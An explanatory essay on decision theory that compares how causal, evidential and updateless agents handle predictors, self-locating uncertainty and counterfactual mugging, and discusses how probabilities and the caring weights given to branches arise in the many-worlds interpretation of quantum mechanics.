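Few predictors literally run simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. They then generalise the thirder's rule beyond simulations. The agent considers every place in the world where something responds to its plan. It gives each place a probability proportional to how often it expects that place to come up, multiplied by a weight that reflects how strongly the response there changes when the plan changes slightly. When it imagines acting at that place, it imagines the corresponding change in the response. They prove that if every response is differentiable, meaning that it varies smoothly with the probabilities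 in the agent's plan, then the best plan, again judged by its evidential value in advance, survives causal choice.

The mathematics applies equally well to a predictor that reads genes and one that runs simulations, but the beliefs it requires are much harder to accept when the predictor reads genes. An agent can sensibly wonder whether it is a detailed simulation of itself, but it is less clear how it could wonder whether it is a laboratory's reading of its DNA, because such a reading has no thoughts. The probabilities then look more like a device for getting the right answer than like anything the agent could believe.

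### Where the method fails

The best plan can fail the causal test when a predictor's response doesn't vary smoothly with the plan's probabilities. Cooper and colleagues describe a demon that predicts whether an agent will drink a bottle of wine, and poisons it if the agent's plan gives drinking any probability above zero. Clean wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0. The best plan is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this plan knows that the wine is clean. Drinking would gain it 1 if it is the real agent, and would make no difference if it is the prediction, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So drinking looks better, and the plan fails the test.

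They prove that no account of self-location can fix this if it meets two modest conditions: the agent must give some probability to being each exact copy of itself that exists, and none to situations that can't arise under its plan. The trouble comes from the sudden jump in the demon's behaviour. If the demon instead simulated the agent once and poisoned the wine when the simulation drank, the best plan would be to drink with probability 1/202, and this plan would survive.

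The theorems also assume that the agent and everything that responds to it make separate random draws each time they act. Cooper and colleagues show that the result can fail without this assumption.

Even when the method works, it can allow bad plans. In one of their cases, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. This formula follows if she supposes that Theodora simulates her three times on each occasion and follows the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives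 herself a 1 in 7 chance of being real.

With these beliefs, three plans survive causal choice:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last plan is the best possible, and the second is the worst. If Dorothea expects to follow the worst plan, neither cooperating nor defecting looks better to her, so she has no reason to stop.

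### How much this reconciles CDT with choosing in advance

An agent that has already adopted the best plan can therefore often keep to it while reasoning causally at every step, without binding itself or giving its earlier decision any authority. The decision still matters because it determines what the agent should believe. The driver assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit only because he expects to drive on with probability 2/3. A different plan would give him different beliefs, and as Dorothea's case shows, those beliefs may support that plan too. CDT doesn't determine which of these plans the agent should adopt. To choose between them, the agent has to compare their values in advance, as an updateless agent does.

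Counterfactual mugging shows what a causal agent must believe in order to agree with an updateless one. Cooper and colleagues extend their rule to agents that make different observations, by applying it to each observation while holding the agent's responses to the others fixed. Suppose Omega tosses the coin and, if it lands heads, simulates the agent being told that it landed tails. Two things then depend on how the agent responds to hearing "tails": the real payment if the coin landed tails, and Omega's prediction if it landed heads. Each comes up with probability one half, so an agent that hears "tails" thinks it equally likely that it is real or that it is the simulation. Paying is worth

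½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

This equals the value the plan had in advance, and the causal agent pays. It pays because it thinks the coin may really have landed heads, in which case its answer will cause Omega to hand over $10,000, not for the sake of a branch it knows to be closed. If it were certain the coin had landed tails, it would refuse.

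## Does it matter whether the other branches are real?

An agent that has seen a coin land tails has an obvious reason to ignore heads: it didn't happen. This reason would not apply if the coin had landed both ways, as some coins do on one interpretation of quantum mechanics.

In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the ordinary equations of quantum theory apply to everything, including measuring instruments and the people who read them. In this view, called the many-worlds interpretation, if a measurement has two possible results, both occur, and the observer becomes two people who each see one of them. Each result has its own branch, and Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) explain in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that a physical process called decoherence almost completely stops the branches from affecting each other. The other branches still exist, even though a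 person on one branch can't reach them.

### Weights in place of probabilities

Quantum theory gives every branch a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the squared size of a number called the branch's amplitude. The weights of all the branches from a measurement add to 1, and if a branch divides again, the new branches share its weight. For example, physicists can prepare an electron so that a measurement of its spin gives "up" with weight 0.8 and "down" with weight 0.2. In textbook quantum mechanics, only one result occurs, and these weights are the probabilities of the results. In the many-worlds interpretation, both results are certain to occur, so it is unclear what their probabilities could be.

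Someone who believes in many worlds still has to make decisions. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, imagines having to decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her successor who sees "up" will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her successor who sees "down" will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. She knows what will happen to both, so she isn't uncertain about anything. To choose, she has to decide how much one successor's olives matter compared with the other's chocolate.

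Greaves proposes that a rational agent cares about each successor in proportion to the weight of that successor's branch. Suppose chocolate has a utility of 1, getting nothing 0, and olives −1. If "down" has weight 0.8, signing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so she should sign. If "down" has weight 0.2, signing is worth −0.6, so she shouldn't. This is the usual expected utility calculation with weights in place of probabilities. Greaves follows Parfit, who thought what matters in survival is that some later person has the right mental and causal connections to you, so someone with several such successors has reason to care about them all.

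Caring equally about every branch, on the grounds that all are equally real, would have strange results. *Ethics in Many Worlds*, a forum post, shows this with a simplified model in which each world becomes ten worlds every day. Suppose you can have five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days' time. If you count branches, the later visit is far better, because it gives ten billion people two hours each. If you use weights, the ten billion branches together count for no more than today's single branch, so five hours today is better.

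Greaves rejects equal concern because the number of branches isn't well defined. The number depends on how finely one divides the world, and a slightly different division can greatly change how many branches contain chocolate without changing their total weight.

The physicist David Deutsch tried to derive the weights from more basic principles. Suppose "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has 1/3. An experimenter could link "up" to two further results of equal weight, giving three branches of weight 1/3 each. By symmetry, the agent should care equally about the three, and so twice as much about "up" as about "down". Deutsch then assumes that the way the experimenter measures the spin makes no difference, so the same answer holds for a direct measurement with only two branches. Greaves points out that anyone who counts branches will reject this assumption. She thinks believers in many worlds can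 accept as a basic principle that they should care about branches in proportion to their weight, much as most people accept without proof that they should care about their own future.

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue instead that an observer should treat weights as ordinary probabilities. After the world has branched but before the observer has seen the result, the observer doesn't know which branch they are on, and the weights serve as probabilities for each possibility. Critics reply that this uncertainty comes too late to guide a choice made before the measurement. An agent that has already seen tails no longer has this uncertainty, so it gives that agent no reason to include the heads branch in its expected utility.

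### Wallace's diachronic consistency

The philosopher David Wallace developed Deutsch's argument into a formal proof that rational agents must use the weights. One of his axioms, diachronic consistency, applies when an agent has two ways of continuing after a measurement. If every later self finds the first at least as good as the second, the earlier self should too. If at least one later self also strictly prefers the first, the earlier self should strictly prefer it as well.

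The axiom lets the later selves' preferences determine how the agent ranks plans beforehand. Suppose a quantum measurement decides whether the agent in the money tree can choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The branch with the choice has weight 0.25. The successor on that branch prefers the $3,000, and the other successor gets nothing either way. Diachronic consistency therefore requires the agent to prefer, before the measurement, the plan of taking the $3,000. Planning to gamble violates the axiom, even if the agent would be resolute enough to carry out the plan.

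Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argues that Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency contains a second requirement that Wallace doesn't discuss. Wallace presents the axiom as a way to prevent conflicts between an agent and its future selves. According to Mandolesi, that part already follows from another of Wallace's axioms, on which preferences between acts depend only on the final states they lead to. Diachronic consistency adds the requirement that an agent comparing two acts ignore every branch on which it is indifferent between them, which is separability applied to branches that exist.

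Mandolesi illustrates the problem with three bets on electrons that have equal weights for "up" and "down":

- Bet A pays $1,000 on "up" and costs $100 on "down".
- Bet B pays $1,000 on "up" and nothing on "down".
- Bet C is bet B, followed by bet A on the "down" branch.

If the agent would rather take bet A than do nothing, diachronic consistency requires it to prefer C to B. This is easy to justify with weights, because C is worth ½ × $1,000 + ¼ × $1,000 − ¼ × $100 = $725 and B is worth $500. But the axiom is supposed to help prove that agents should use weights, so justifying it with weights would be circular. Without weights, an agent on the "down" branch might reason that some of its other selves already have $1,000, and that bet A would add more selves with $1,000 along with one who has lost $100. Mandolesi sees nothing in the physics that makes this unreasonable.

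The objection is a good one against Wallace's proof, but it is weaker against Greaves, who doesn't claim to prove that agents must use weights. It also makes preferences like those Machina defended easier to understand. If the other results happen to real people, the agent may care how evenly its successors share the gains and losses. Blackshaw and Franklin mention such a rule, based on distributive justice, which the philosopher Huw Price proposed as an alternative to Wallace's. An agent that follows it may choose differently on one branch because of what its other selves have received.

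Another criticism is that the proof may be circular. Decoherence leaves a little interference between branches, and physicists usually ignore it because its weight is tiny. Several critics argue that ignoring it for that reason already treats weights as probabilities. If so, Wallace can't use decoherence to define the branches and then derive the probabilities from those branches.

### After the split

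Suppose Greaves has signed the form and one of her successors has the chocolate. This successor can eat it now, worth 1, or save it for later, worth 0.7. The other successor is eating olives, worth −1. If the chocolate branch has weight 0.8 and the successor with the chocolate still cares about both branches, eating it now is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and saving it is worth 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. The olives take 0.2 off both options, so they cancel when the options are compared, just as unreachable branches do in an ordinary tree.

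The weight of the agent's own branch doesn't affect this choice either, because it multiplies the value of both options. In the discussion of *Ethics in Many Worlds*, the post's author worries that people's welfare must matter much less today than it did yesterday, since their branch has divided so many times. But nobody can trade today's welfare for yesterday's. Everything a person can still affect lies on their present branch or on branches that split from it, and the same reduction applies to all of it.

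So for ordinary acts, an agent that cares about every branch makes the same choices as one that cares only about its own. As long as it uses weights, it also makes the same choices as someone who thinks only one result occurred.

### Omega tosses a quantum coin

Now suppose Omega uses an electron instead of a coin, with equal weights for "up" and "down", and calls the results heads and tails. The agent sees tails, and Omega asks for $100. On the other branch, a successor of the same earlier person receives $10,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would pay.

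With a quantum coin, somebody does receive the $10,000, which answers the updateful objection to paying that nobody ever would. An agent that refused in the original case because it cares only about what really happens should therefore reconsider, but one that refused because it cares only about what happens to itself, or on its own branch, has no such reason to.

Greaves's proposal doesn't settle which kind of agent to be. It concerns how much a person should care about their successors, and the person who sees heads isn't a successor of the person who sees tails. Greaves says explicitly that although they share a past, neither is related to the other as a person is to their own later self. Before the measurement, the agent had reason to care equally about both. Afterwards, the agent that saw tails could view the other as a kind of twin, whose interests might matter to it a great deal or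 hardly at all.

Diachronic consistency doesn't settle the matter either. If the plan is to pay, the person who sees heads is $10,000 better off and the person who sees tails is $100 worse off. If each considers only their own branch, they prefer different plans, so the axiom implies nothing about what the earlier self should prefer. If we instead hold Omega's prediction fixed, the person who sees heads gets the same amount whatever happens on tails, and the person who sees tails does better by refusing. The earlier self must then prefer refusing. So we can't apply the axiom until we have decided whether the prediction should vary with the choice.

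To pay, an agent that cares about the other branch must also believe that its choice makes a difference there. Paying can't cause anything on the heads branch, because the branches no longer interact. So a CDT agent that cares equally about the person on each branch still refuses. It thinks that Omega has either predicted payment or not, and that paying would only take $100 from one of them.

For an EDT agent that cares about both, paying is good evidence that the person on the other branch has received $10,000. This differs from the original case, because the heads branch still exists after the agent has seen tails. With a perfect predictor, the value of paying compared with refusing is:

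| Theory | If the agent cares only about its own branch | If it cares about both branches by weight |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$100 | −$50 |
| EDT | −$100 | +$4,950 |

An agent can care somewhat about the other person and only partly trust the link between its choice and the prediction. Suppose it cares a tenth as much about the other person as about itself, and paying makes it 50 percentage points more likely that the other person received the $10,000. Paying is then worth 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $500 to the agent, more than the $100 it costs. If either the 0.1 or the 0.5 were zero, no prize would be large enough to justify paying.

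### Should the agent care about the other branch?

The forum post *MWI, copies and probability* argues that many-worlds physics gives people a strong reason to care about copies of themselves, although its author's survey suggested that most people find this counterintuitive. The argument is persuasive for future copies, because an agent that cared only about its surviving successors would accept almost any risk of death for a small reward. It is less persuasive for someone on a branch that has already split off, since an agent can be indifferent to that person and still look after its own future.

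In the discussion of *SUDT*, an online essay about updateless decision theory, the stakes are a very good or very bad future for a whole world. A decider who is indifferent to worlds he doesn't live in chooses the policy that is best for his own. This may leave many other versions of him with the bad future, but it is consistent with what he cares about. Calling him callous is a moral criticism, which has more force if the other versions exist, but it doesn't show that he miscalculated.

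The agent's choice could also matter on the heads branch in another way. *SUDT* suggests that if all possible experiences exist, an agent that has been told how the coin landed also exists in the world where it landed the other way, and its choices affect what happens there. With a quantum coin, this could be literally true if Omega makes its prediction on the heads branch by simulating the agent hearing "tails". A CDT agent that suspects it is the simulation may then pay, as it would with an ordinary coin.

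Nesov seems to have anticipated the many-worlds reply. In a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*, he stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way on nearly all branches by weight. If heads has a weight of one in a million, caring about the people who see heads adds about one cent to the value of paying. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss it thought heads and tails were equally likely to be the result on nearly all branches. So its reason for paying in the original case can't be that someone on another branch receives the money.
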